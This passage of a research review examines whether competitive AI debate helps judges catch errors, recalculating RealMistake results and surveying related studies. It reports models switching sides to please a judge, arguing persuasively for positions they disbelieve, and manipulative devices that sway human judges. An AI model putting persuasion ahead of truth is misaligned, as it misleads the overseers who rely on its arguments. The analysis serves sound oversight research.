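| Two copies that see each other's bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

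Telling the models the correct odds helped a great deal, although they may have just repeated the number, and their bets still crept up afterwards. Showing them each other's bets made almost no difference. For anyone reading transcripts, the most relevant result is that the debaters grew more confident on average over the rounds, even though each had read two speeches against its position by the closing speech.

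People also overestimate their chances of winning. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models or reasoning models were less overconfident.

### Confidence in winning and confidence in an argument

A high bet does not necessarily mean that a debater's argument is overconfident. The bet is on winning, so a debater that knows its side is false but expects to fool the judge could bet high in good faith. The bets in the main experiment were also private, whereas a judge in error detection reacts to the wording of the messages. A debater's tone could differ from its bet in either direction, for example if it bet only 55 but called its opponent's case fundamentally flawed. Policy motions also have no answer key, so the experiment cannot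 show whether the debaters were surer of false claims than of true ones.

The results therefore make the overconfidence that Chen and colleagues describe more believable but don't confirm it. They suggest that a debater's stated confidence is a poor way to choose between two sides. If both debaters say they are more than 75% sure, the judge learns very little from either number.

Confidence measured inside the model may be more informative. *The Confident Liar* (2026) reports a debate between two models, a "Constructor" and an "Auditor", on a task of scoring work against a rubric. It measured confidence using log-probabilities, which reflect the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. Another model graded the reasoning and flagged critical failures. The confidence measure ranked a critical failure as more suspect than sound reasoning about 80% of the time for the Constructor,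 but only 63% for the Auditor, compared with 50% for guessing. Debaters in error detection criticise or defend someone else's answer, which seems closer to the Auditor's job, so even this kind of confidence may be a weak guide to their mistakes.

### Arguing against one's own belief

If models argued much less persuasively for claims they disbelieve, assigning sides would do less damage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. To find out what four models believed, they asked each one every question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model became inconsistent, leaving 145 of 300. The models, which included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, debated each other with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In debates where the two debaters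 wrote at the same time, each model argued both sides of every question.

All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against that model's own belief, it rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant. The models also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more when they argued against their beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison with people holds.

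A simpler explanation is that the judge favored positions it already held. In the debates where both sides wrote at once, the judge picked the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part in this. The debaters also shared many priorities, such as putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge shared those priorities too, a debater that argued for its own belief was usually telling the judge what it already thought, and could win with the worse argument.

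For error detection, this would mean that a judge is relatively safe if it already leans towards the truth but at risk of being misled if it shares the debaters' mistake, which is especially likely when the judge and a debater are the same model. The results also suggest that a clear, well-supported argument is not a reliable sign that a debater believes its side. A reader can instead check the verdict the debater gave before the debate. However, the evidence comes from questions without correct answers, and Carro and colleagues describe their measure of belief as relatively weak.

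The experiment by Carro and colleagues also shows that models readily put persuasion ahead of belief. Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief. The models frequently switched to the side that such a judge would favour, but rarely did so without the description.

### Why judges accept such arguments

Presentation can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In each, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had instructions not to invent facts. Each person read one debate but not the story, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

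Liu and colleagues built 68 debates from four stories. Four were plain versions, and in the other 64 one side used one of these devices:

- Anchoring relies on people's tendency to judge later evidence in the light of what they read first.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer, with an additional supporting reason.
- Fallacies include attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim and pretending that there are only two options.
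- Jargon makes an argument sound expert without adding substance.

On average, a device shifted people's choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the device from one side to the other would change the split by about 17 points. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The study was too small to show which devices work, or whether some work better than others.

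The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or padding, because Liu and colleagues showed people only manipulated debates that had already swayed a model judge. They tested each one on six models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the device and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version.

The opponent also had no chance to expose the device. To isolate the effect of presentation, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain version, so the rebuttals answered an argument that the reader never saw in that form. This removed the main protection that debate is supposed to offer. An opponent who could point out that a long passage of jargon had no substance might have reduced the shift.

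Few readers noticed the devices on their own. When asked after their decision, 30% correctly identified the side that used one, and 11% identified the type. Readers who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a device may help people discount it, but because the question came after the decision, people who had already rejected a side may instead have been quicker to call it biased.

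Speaking order also seemed to matter. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so about six in ten sided with the first speaker either way. But Liu and colleagues never reversed the order within a story, and with only four stories, the first speaker may just have had the better material. Carro and colleagues found that their model judge instead favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns.

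None of the four devices exactly matches the overconfident tone that Chen and colleagues describe. Judges in error detection can also see the task and the answer, whereas these readers had no story to consult, and that difference may be important. Among the 242 people who explained their decision, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Better detectives may already pay more attention to physical evidence, so the result doesn't prove that directing people to it would help. In the bridge item, the equivalent would be searching the answer for the word "lanes" before reading either debater.

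## Comparing competitive debate with a single model

A debate uses several times as many model calls as a single check, so it is worth running only if the judge finds more errors than one of the models would find alone. Chen and colleagues tested this on RealMistake, and competitive debate scored below the better single model in all six pairings they report. The gap ranged from 2 to 57 points of F2, a score that gives recall more weight than precision.

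### The main experiment

The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model first checked the answers alone. Chen and colleagues then had models debate in pairs, and the first debater's model also served as the judge. Two of the six pairings use the same two models in opposite orders, which shows what happens when the other model judges.

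Debate was also compared with a vote that uses the two models' shared verdict when they agree and picks one of their verdicts at random when they disagree. For GPT-4o mini and Llama, this vote scored 81.5 in the 2025 version, about the same as either model alone. Settling disagreements at random gains nothing from the second model, but it does little harm when the two are about equally good.

The table shows the main F2 scores on GPT-4's answers, averaged over the three tasks. The last two rows come from a separate test with two copies of GPT-4o mini.

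| Checker | Judge | Average F2 | Loss against the better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | none | 82.2 | |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | none | 81.7 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | none | 74.1 | |
| GPT-4o mini against Llama | GPT-4o mini | 56.4 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini against Llama | Llama | 80.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini against DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o mini | 24.9 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o mini against its copy | GPT-4o mini | 61.2 | 21.0 |
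| GPT-4o mini against its copy | Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 29.0 |

A figure caption in the 2026 version gives the loss as 14 to 45 points, but the main results give 2.0 to 57.3. These losses are large on this scale, although a judge that flags fewer answers loses F2 points even if its flags are more accurate.

The second set of RealMistake answers, by Llama 2 70B, is easier to check, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 each score about 90 alone. Competition lowered the score here too, in all four pairings Chen and colleagues tried. When GPT-4o mini debated Llama 3.1, the score was 64.5 with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 85.9 with Llama 3.1 as the judge.

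### Ten runs instead of one

The near-tie in the table, 80.2 with Llama as the judge, comes from one run, so it is weak evidence that competition does almost no harm if the right model judges. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, competitive debate averaged only 71.0 with Llama as the judge and 62.1 with GPT-4o mini, against 81.0 for a single model. The spread between runs was 1.5 points for both GPT-4o mini as the judge and the single model.

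The repeated runs therefore strengthen the main finding, since a 19-point gap is far too large to come from chance variation between runs. But they also make the choice of judge look less important. As the judge of this pair, Llama did 24 points better than GPT-4o mini in the single runs, but 9 points better over ten runs. The ten-run averages are the better figures to quote where they exist.

The spread measures only how much the models' output varies when they check the same answers again. RealMistake has 420 GPT-4 answers from three kinds of task, so the loss on other answers could be quite different even though the runs agree closely.

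### The judge and the opponent

Llama was still the better judge. On Llama 2's answers, it also lost less than GPT-4o mini when the opponent was Mistral 7B, a much weaker model (8.0 points against 19.0). Chen and colleagues don't establish why. GPT-4o mini is just as good at finding errors alone, so skill at finding errors evidently doesn't make a model good at judging arguments about them. Reversing a pair may also change which debater's message the judge reads first, which could explain part of the difference.

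DeepSeek-R1 was the most damaging opponent. In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues attributed this to its debating skill, which lets it easily defeat a model such as Llama. The results for the other opponents only partly fit this explanation. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, it did worse against Llama than against the weaker Mistral, which fits the explanation. But when Llama was the judge, Mistral did more damage than GPT-4o mini on both sets of answers.

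Skill also cannot explain the result if it only means that the judge adopts DeepSeek-R1's opinion, because a judge who always did that would score about 74, as DeepSeek-R1 does alone, not 25. The F1 and F2 scores in the 2025 version determine how many errors each checker found in the maths problems. Of the 87 maths answers that contain an error, GPT-4o mini flagged 85 alone and DeepSeek-R1 flagged 74, so both must have flagged at least 72 of the same answers. After their debate, the judge flagged only 30, so it missed at least 42 errors that both models had found alone.

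All 42 were forced debates, in which the judge believed the model that had to argue against its own first verdict. Forced debates don't always end that badly. When Llama judged its own debate with GPT-4o mini, it flagged 85 of the 87 errors by the same calculation, one fewer than it found alone. However, that result comes from the single run that proved too favourable.

### Two copies of one model

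Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini debate a copy of itself. At temperature 0, two copies should reach the same verdict before the debate, so every debate is forced. The second debater also has no knowledge that the first one lacks. With GPT-4o mini also serving as the judge, the average F2 was 61.2, compared with 82.2 for one copy working alone.

Using a different model as the opponent helped surprisingly little. GPT-4o mini scored 56.4 as the judge of a debate with Llama (62.1 over ten runs), about the same as with a copy of itself. Competition either failed to bring out whatever Llama noticed that GPT-4o mini had missed, or caused enough mistakes elsewhere to cancel the benefit.

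The copies did the most harm on the answerability questions, where the score fell from 74.7 to 42.3. On the other two tasks it fell by 15 and 16 points. This fits the theory that competition is most dangerous when the judge cannot check what the debaters say, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model judging its own copies.

With Mistral 7B as the judge, the debate between the two copies of GPT-4o mini scored 53.2. Mistral scores 65.3 when it checks the answers alone, according to the 2025 version. It therefore did worse with the debate than without it, even though GPT-4o mini is a much better checker. This is an unwelcome result for scalable oversight, which depends on a weak judge learning from stronger debaters.

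### Longer debates

Chen and colleagues found that competitive debate became less accurate when they allowed more model calls. If the judge decides wrongly because the debaters haven't had time to expose each other's mistakes, a longer debate should have improved accuracy. They also varied the number of rounds and report that only the collaborative form was robust to the change.

More rounds would help if the debaters had more evidence to offer, but in a case like the notebook problem they soon run out of it. Prasad and Nguyen found that debaters also tend to grow surer of winning, so later rounds may add confidence but no new evidence.

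### What changed between the versions

In the 2025 version, titled *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen and colleagues wrote that competition lowers performance by up to 15% compared with a single model. But in that version's table, GPT-4o mini lost 24.9 points when debating Llama and 57.3 when debating DeepSeek-R1.

The 2025 table had eight pairings and the 2026 table has six. The score for GPT-4o mini against Llama changed from 57.3 to 56.4. The text of the 2026 version still puts the advantage of having Llama as the judge at 22.9 points, which matches the old table; the new table gives 23.8. Such slips are small compared with the losses, but they are a reason to take figures from the tables rather than the captions or text.

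The additions are the more important changes. The ten runs show that the loss is stable for at least one pair, and the test with two copies separates the effect of competing from that of adding another model's knowledge. The larger call budgets make it hard to argue that competition failed for lack of computation.

### Competition in question answering

Other researchers have compared debate with simpler methods, mostly on questions with a known answer. Two of these comparisons include a competitive method. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, which made 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The main baseline was a single model told to think step by step. No debate method did significantly better than this baseline in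 more than 20% of the combinations, even though the debates used about six model calls per question.

Four of the five methods are cooperative in some form. In the competitive one, Multi-Persona, one debater proposes an answer, a "devil" has to disagree with it, and a judge decides. With GPT-4o mini, Multi-Persona scored below the single model on all nine benchmarks. On a set of difficult maths problems, it got 51.9% right, compared with 72.9% for the single model and 75.4% for Society of Minds, a consensus-seeking method.

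The debaters in these tests were copies of one model. When Zhang and colleagues let each debater draw its responses at random from several different models, all the debate methods improved. This supports the idea that a debate needs debaters who know different things, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether competition uses those differences in knowledge well.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared competition and consensus more directly. It used 13 sets of questions, seven with text alone and six with images, and took 500 questions from each where possible. The table gives the average accuracy on the text questions. The vote takes the most common of five answers from the same model, and the consensus column shows the better known of the two consensus methods tested.

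| Model | One answer | Vote over five answers | Consensus-seeking debate | Competitive debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Competitive debate did worse than a single answer with all five models, while consensus-seeking debate did slightly better than the vote with four of them. Competition tended to hurt stronger models less. For example, the weaker of the two Qwen models lost 12.9 points and the stronger one lost 1.7. But GPT-4o mini, the most accurate of the five, lost 6.1 points. On questions with images, competition did slightly better than a single answer for two out of five models.

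These two studies are not fully independent, because Li and colleagues tested the same competitive method as Zhang and colleagues under another name. Tian Liang and colleagues published the method in 2024. Chen and colleagues also tested it on RealMistake, with Llama and GPT-4o mini, and its F2 scores averaged 68.8 over the three tasks. That is higher than the score of Chen and colleagues' own competitive procedure with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but 13 points below GPT-4o mini alone. So competition has failed in several settings, but most of the evidence outside error detection concerns this one method.

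The tasks also differ. In question answering, a debater often has to choose among many possible answers, and a devil that must disagree can be wrong in many ways. Error detection has only two verdicts, and a debater may be able to defend the false one just by reading a requirement generously.

### Consensus and the strength of a simple vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied only debates in which models revise their answers after reading those of their peers, so its results are not direct evidence about competition. It examined how much of the benefit of debate comes from the discussion and how much from having several answers to choose from. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers compared the majority answer before discussion with the result afterwards. For Qwen 2.5 7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the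 best form of debate and 76.9% for the vote without debate. When every copy read every other copy's answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds of debate to 70.5% after five.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how beliefs change. Suppose a debater gives the correct answer a weight of 3 and a wrong one a weight of 2, which makes it 60% confident in the correct answer. It then reads the answer of a peer with the same beliefs and adds 1 to the weight of whichever answer the peer chose. The peer is right 60% of the time, which raises the debater's confidence to 67%, and wrong 40% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. The average is still 60%. They prove that this average stays the same in every round, so discussion changes the debaters' beliefs without making them more accurate on average.

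In this model, a debater counts its peers' answers and ignores their reasons. This fairly describes models that simply follow the majority, but it leaves out the possibility that one debater gives a good reason and the others recognise it. The proof therefore explains why a discussion may add nothing, but it doesn't show that it never can. Anyone running a check should compare a debate with a vote that uses the same number of calls, because a debate that beats a single call to one model may still do worse than the vote.

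Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared a single model with four kinds of team on longer tasks, such as financial research, web browsing and fixing software. They tested 260 configurations, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave the single model and the teams the same computing budget. In one kind of team, the models debate until they reach a consensus. According to the 2025 preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, this team did 74.5% better than a single model on the financial tasks, which divide easily into parts, and 41.5% worse on a planning task where each step depends on the one before.

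The single model's accuracy when working alone was the best predictor of whether a team would help. When it was above about 45%, adding models tended not to help. Kim and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of their validation configurations. The exact number can't apply to error detection, because a checker that guesses between two verdicts is right about half the time, which is already above the threshold. The general idea may still apply, since a good checker gives more correct verdicts that a team could overturn. But Kim and colleagues didn't test competing teams or error detection.

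A weak single model does not guarantee that a team will do better, either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a test of this on customer service tasks. In the two cases where the single model was weak and a team was expected to help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points.

### Newer models and newer tests

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 date from July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. All three are well behind the models of late 2026, so the size of the losses may be out of date. It is hard to predict whether the losses would be larger or smaller with newer models. A better judge should be harder to fool, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that competition does less damage to stronger models. But a better debater can also make a better case for a false verdict, as DeepSeek-R1 may have done.

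*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines how debate affects judges. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate helped when the judge's earlier belief was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Llama and Gemma judges drifted towards chance instead. In one condition, the accuracy of Gemma judges that had started from a correct belief fell from 61.5% to 28.4%, while their stated confidence stayed at about 94%. In another condition, the accuracy of such judges depended heavily on the order of the arguments. It went from 77.0% before the debate to 94.8% with one order and 29.3% with the order reversed. A comparison that uses only one order could therefore make a debate look very good or very bad.

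In a test at Meta, by contrast, debate improved error detection. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had one model list the faulty cells in 100 tables of public data while a second model, the critic, challenged the list for up to three rounds. With Claude 4 Sonnet, F1 rose from 19.1 for a single model to 46.5 with the critic, and both precision and recall improved. The debates used about six times as many tokens as the single model.

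Gemini 3.1 Pro also seemed to gain a lot from the critic, but the single model had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because a program couldn't read its output. After Parmar and colleagues gave stricter formatting instructions, the critic's advantage fell to 1.4 points. Claude's gain is still a counterexample to the idea that criticism always makes error detection worse, but the experiment didn't test the competitive procedure. The critic could accept the list if it found nothing wrong, and it could check each objection against the table. No model had to defend an assigned side, and there was no separate judge to persuade.

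Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a more elaborate procedure on 300 real claims. One model quotes evidence for or against the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. A third judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which model proposed it or what it was meant to prove. A program then derives the verdict from the quotations that survive. This procedure was right on only 153 to 164 claims, while a single small model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186, and a vote over five of its readings was right on 196.

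The cause was that the procedure declined to decide on almost half of the claims, not debate hacking. When Pavlíček and colleagues used the small model's verdict wherever the procedure reached none, the total rose to 195, about the same as the vote and at a similar cost. Changing the model that assessed the quotations affected the outcome, but changing the models that proposed the evidence made almost no difference. In the debates on RealMistake, by contrast, replacing Llama with DeepSeek-R1 as the opponent lowered GPT-4o mini's score as the judge by more than 30 points.

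## Checking whether a lower score means worse judgement

A judge's F2 can fall because it has become worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones, or just because it says "error" less often. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many real errors it flagged and how many sound answers it flagged by mistake. Chen and colleagues don't publish these counts, so the ones below are calculated from the F1 and F2 scores in their tables.

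### From F scores back to counts

Precision (P) and recall (R) determine both F scores, so the two scores together determine P and R. Turning the formulas upside down gives

2/F1 = 1/P + 1/R

5/F2 = 1/P + 4/R

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 3/R, and therefore

1/R = (5/F2 − 2/F1) / 3

1/P = 2/F1 − 1/R

For the debate between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 49.59 and an F2 of 39.27. If P is precision and R is recall, then 1/P + 1/R = 2/F1 = 2/0.4959 = 4.033, and 1/P + 4/R = 5/F2 = 5/0.3927 = 12.732. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3/R = 8.699, so 1/R is 2.900 and recall is 0.345. The maths set has 140 answers, of which 87 are faulty, so the judge caught 30 of the 87. 1/P is 4.033 − 2.900 = 1.133, so the judge raised 1.133 flags for every real error it caught, or 34 flags in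 all, including four false alarms.

The results come out as whole numbers for the maths and answerability tasks, which is a useful check on the method. They don't for fact verification, where the scores fit 85 faulty answers rather than the stated 88. Some items in that task may not have been scored, so the tables below omit it.

The F scores don't count sound answers that the judge correctly passed, so the calculation still has to assume that all 140 items received a verdict and that 53 of them were therefore sound. This can't be far wrong for at least one run on the maths task, because the judge in that run wrongly flagged 48 sound answers.

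GPT-4o mini judges every debate in both tables. Accuracy is the share of the 140 verdicts that were right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty answers that the checker flagged and the share of sound answers that it passed.

Maths problems:

| Checker | Real errors flagged (of 87) | Sound answers wrongly flagged (of 53) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 85 | 44 | 67% | 57% |
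| Competitive, with Llama | 56 | 28 | 58% | 56% |
| Collaborative, with Llama | 87 | 48 | 66% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 80% | 78% |
| Competitive, with DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 4 | 56% | 63% |
| Collaborative, with DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 32 | 75% | 68% |
| Flagging every answer | 87 | 53 | 62% | 50% |

Answerability questions:

| Checker | Real errors flagged (of 87) | Sound answers wrongly flagged (of 53) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
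|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 68 | 39 | 59% | 52% |
| Competitive, with Llama | 32 | 12 | 52% | 57% |
| Collaborative, with Llama | 78 | 42 | 64% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 47 | 17 | 59% | 61% |
| Competitive, with DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 10 | 38% | 46% |
| Collaborative, with DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 28 | 63% | 60% |
| Flagging every answer | 87 | 53 | 62% | 50% |

The competitive rows for Llama use the 2026 table. The 2025 scores differ slightly and give counts of 57 and 27 on maths and 34 and 14 on answerability, which changes nothing important. All these counts come from single runs. For the ten repeated runs, Chen and colleagues report only F2, and one score isn't enough to recover two counts.

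### Flagging every answer

A program that flags every answer as faulty without reading it has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of faulty answers. About 62% of GPT-4's answers are faulty, so the program's F2 on them averages about 89 over the three tasks. That is higher than the average of any model or debate in the 2026 table, although a few of them beat it by about a point on maths. It also matches the human experts, whose average F2 is 89.4 when calculated from the precision and recall that Kamoi and colleagues report. On Llama 2's answers, about 80% of which are faulty, the program would average 95, which is also higher than any model or debate.

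The same thing happens with F1, though to a lesser degree. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a checker with no information about individual items maximises its expected F1 by flagging all of them. Each additional flag is as likely to be right as the others, and the gain in recall always outweighs the effect of the extra false flags. Kamoi and colleagues included a baseline that flags answers at random, but it flags only as many as are faulty, so its F1 is about 62. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 77, which is higher than the average for any of the six single models in the 2025 table.

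A high F2 on this benchmark is poor evidence that a checker can recognise errors. Working alone, GPT-4o mini flagged 129 of the 140 maths answers, including 44 of the 53 sound ones. It made 46 mistakes, while DeepSeek-R1 made 28. Yet GPT-4o mini has the higher F2, 89.1 against 84.7, because it missed only two errors.

This ranking depends on how many answers are faulty. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) shows that F1 rises with the share of positive cases even if the checker is no better at recognising them, and the same is true of F2. If only 10% of the answers were faulty and each model kept its rates of catching errors and raising false alarms, GPT-4o mini's F2 would fall to 39 and DeepSeek-R1's to 57, while flagging every answer would score 36. Someone who used the benchmark's F2 scores to choose a checker for everyday work could easily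 choose the wrong one.

### A score that counts both kinds of answer equally

Balanced accuracy doesn't reward indiscriminate flagging. A checker that flags everything gets all the faulty answers right and all the sound ones wrong, which averages to 50%. Flagging nothing also gives 50%, and tossing a coin gives 50% on average. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes the measure as accuracy adjusted for how common each class is. It is the accuracy the checker would have if half the answers were faulty.

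*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose models that act as judges. In one of its examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. One judge catches 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and another catches 47 with 69 false alarms. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), but the second has the higher F1 because violations are rare, which favours the judge that flags fewer responses. On RealMistake, where most answers are faulty, F1 tends to favour the judge that flags more.

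Their main concern is comparing how often different models misbehave. If a judge flags a share R of faulty answers and a share f of sound ones, the difference between two models' flag rates is R − f times the difference between their error rates. R − f equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, and is about 0.05 for GPT-4o mini judging alone on answerability questions. If one model were wrong on 20% of questions and another on 40%, the judge would flag only about one percentage point more of the second model's answers.

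### The shift towards "no error"

Much of the drop in F2 under competition comes from judges saying "no error" more often. When GPT-4o mini judged its debate with Llama on maths, it flagged 84 errors, down from 129. It caught 29 fewer real errors but also raised 16 fewer false alarms, so its balanced accuracy hardly changed. On answerability, F2 fell by more than 30 points while balanced accuracy rose from 52% to 57%. Collaboration had a far higher F2 than competition, but its balanced accuracy was 55%.

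All three figures are close to the 50% that a judge with no skill would score, so this result is not good evidence that competition succeeded. Of the 107 answerability answers that GPT-4o mini flagged when judging alone, 64% were faulty, compared with 62% of the whole set, so it had little judgement that the debate could damage.

The debate did little better than discarding flags at random. If GPT-4o mini had kept a random 84 of its 129 maths flags, about 55 would have been real errors and 29 false alarms. After the debate, it had 56 real errors and 28 false alarms. On answerability, random discarding would have left about 28 real errors and 16 false alarms, while the debate left 32 and 12. The debate did slightly better there, but chance could explain the difference.

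The forced debates probably cause some of this shift. A checker that flags nearly everything starts most debates with the verdict "error", so when a debate changes its verdict, the change is usually to "no error". But even if the debates made its verdicts completely random, it would still flag about half the answers, or 70. It flagged only 44 in the answerability debates with Llama and 20 in those with DeepSeek-R1, so something else also pushed its verdicts towards "no error". Persuasive debaters on that side could have this effect, as in the notebook example, but so could a judge that accepts an error only on strong proof, and the counts can't distinguish the two explanations.

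Debates between two copies of GPT-4o mini show the same shift, without any gain from a second model's knowledge. Competition between the copies led the judge to flag 67 real errors and 35 sound answers on maths, and 34 real errors and 20 sound answers on answerability. Balanced accuracy was 55% on maths and 51% on answerability, both slightly below the single model. With Llama as the judge, there was almost no shift in the single run. On maths, Llama caught one fewer error than it had alone and raised one more false alarm (45 against 44).

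### The loss with DeepSeek-R1

The debates with DeepSeek-R1 led to worse judgement, not just more caution. DeepSeek-R1 alone could tell faulty maths answers from sound ones fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 78%, but the judge reached only 63% after DeepSeek-R1 debated GPT-4o mini. On answerability, balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 46%, and half of the judge's 20 flags were false alarms, slightly more than random flagging would have produced.

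GPT-4o mini did better on maths when judging the debate than it had alone (63% against 57%), so by this measure the debate helped it. But anyone with access to DeepSeek-R1, the better checker, could have used its verdicts directly. The debate was about as useful as keeping a random 34 of DeepSeek-R1's 89 maths flags, which would leave about 28 real errors and 6 false alarms, close to the judge's 30 and 4.

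### When missed errors matter more

Balanced accuracy also weights the two kinds of mistake unequally on RealMistake. It gives faulty and sound answers equal total weight, and sound answers are less common in this dataset, so one false alarm counts as much as 1.6 missed errors. Chen and colleagues prefer F2 because they want a checker to find every error, so they could object that missed errors should count more than false alarms.

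On this benchmark, the reply is strong. Suppose a missed error is as bad as five false alarms. On maths, GPT-4o mini alone misses two errors and raises 44 false alarms, which is equivalent to 54 false alarms, while the total for competition with Llama is equivalent to 183. Competition does worse even if both kinds of mistake count equally, with 59 mistakes against 46 on maths and 67 against 58 on answerability. But flagging every answer would produce 53 false alarms on either task and miss no errors. If missed errors are that serious and most answers are faulty, having a person review everything is better by this measure than relying on GPT-4o mini alone.

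F2 sets a price on missed errors, but not a fixed one. In terms of counts, it is

F2 = 5 · caught / (5 · caught + 4 · missed + false alarms)

which seems to make a missed error four times as bad as a false alarm. But missing an error also means catching one fewer. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, show that maximising an F score is the same as minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of mistake, with weights that depend on the best score the checker can reach. For F2, the exchange rate works out to (5 − F2)/F2 false alarms per missed error. At an F2 of 0.89 that is 4.6, and at 0.50 it is 9.

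F2 is therefore a reasonable main score if a missed error is roughly five to nine times as bad as a false alarm and the test set has about the same share of faulty answers as the real work. If the harm from each kind of mistake is known, it is simpler to add it up directly. The share of faulty answers can reverse the result. If only 10% of answerability answers were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, competition with Llama would do less harm than GPT-4o mini alone unless a missed error were more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

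False alarms sometimes matter more than missed errors. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer. According to ZenML's summary of that work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI favoured precision over recall so that developers would keep trusting the reviewer. Inside the company, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. F2 gives recall more weight than precision, so it would be a poor way to choose such a reviewer.

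### What to report

Anyone who publishes a comparison should report the number of errors caught, errors missed, false alarms and sound answers passed for each task. Readers can then decide how much each kind of mistake matters without having to reconstruct the counts. Items without a usable verdict need a separate count, since they may explain the problem with the fact verification scores.

The results should also report balanced accuracy beside F2, and include the scores of a baseline that flags every answer. Collot and colleagues themselves advise also looking at the separate error rates, because a judge with higher balanced accuracy may still raise too many false alarms for a particular use. An even better test would compare a debate with a single model that flags the same number of answers. The single model could rate its confidence in each error, and the researchers could keep only the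 most confident flags. If the debate then caught more errors, its advantage couldn't be due to flagging more answers.

Each task has 140 items, so the scores are also uncertain. For the balanced accuracies in the tables, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of roughly 4 to 8 points either way. If the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent, competition's 5-point advantage over GPT-4o mini alone on answerability has a margin of about 11 points, so it may not be real. The 15-point loss against DeepSeek-R1 on maths has a margin of about 9, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

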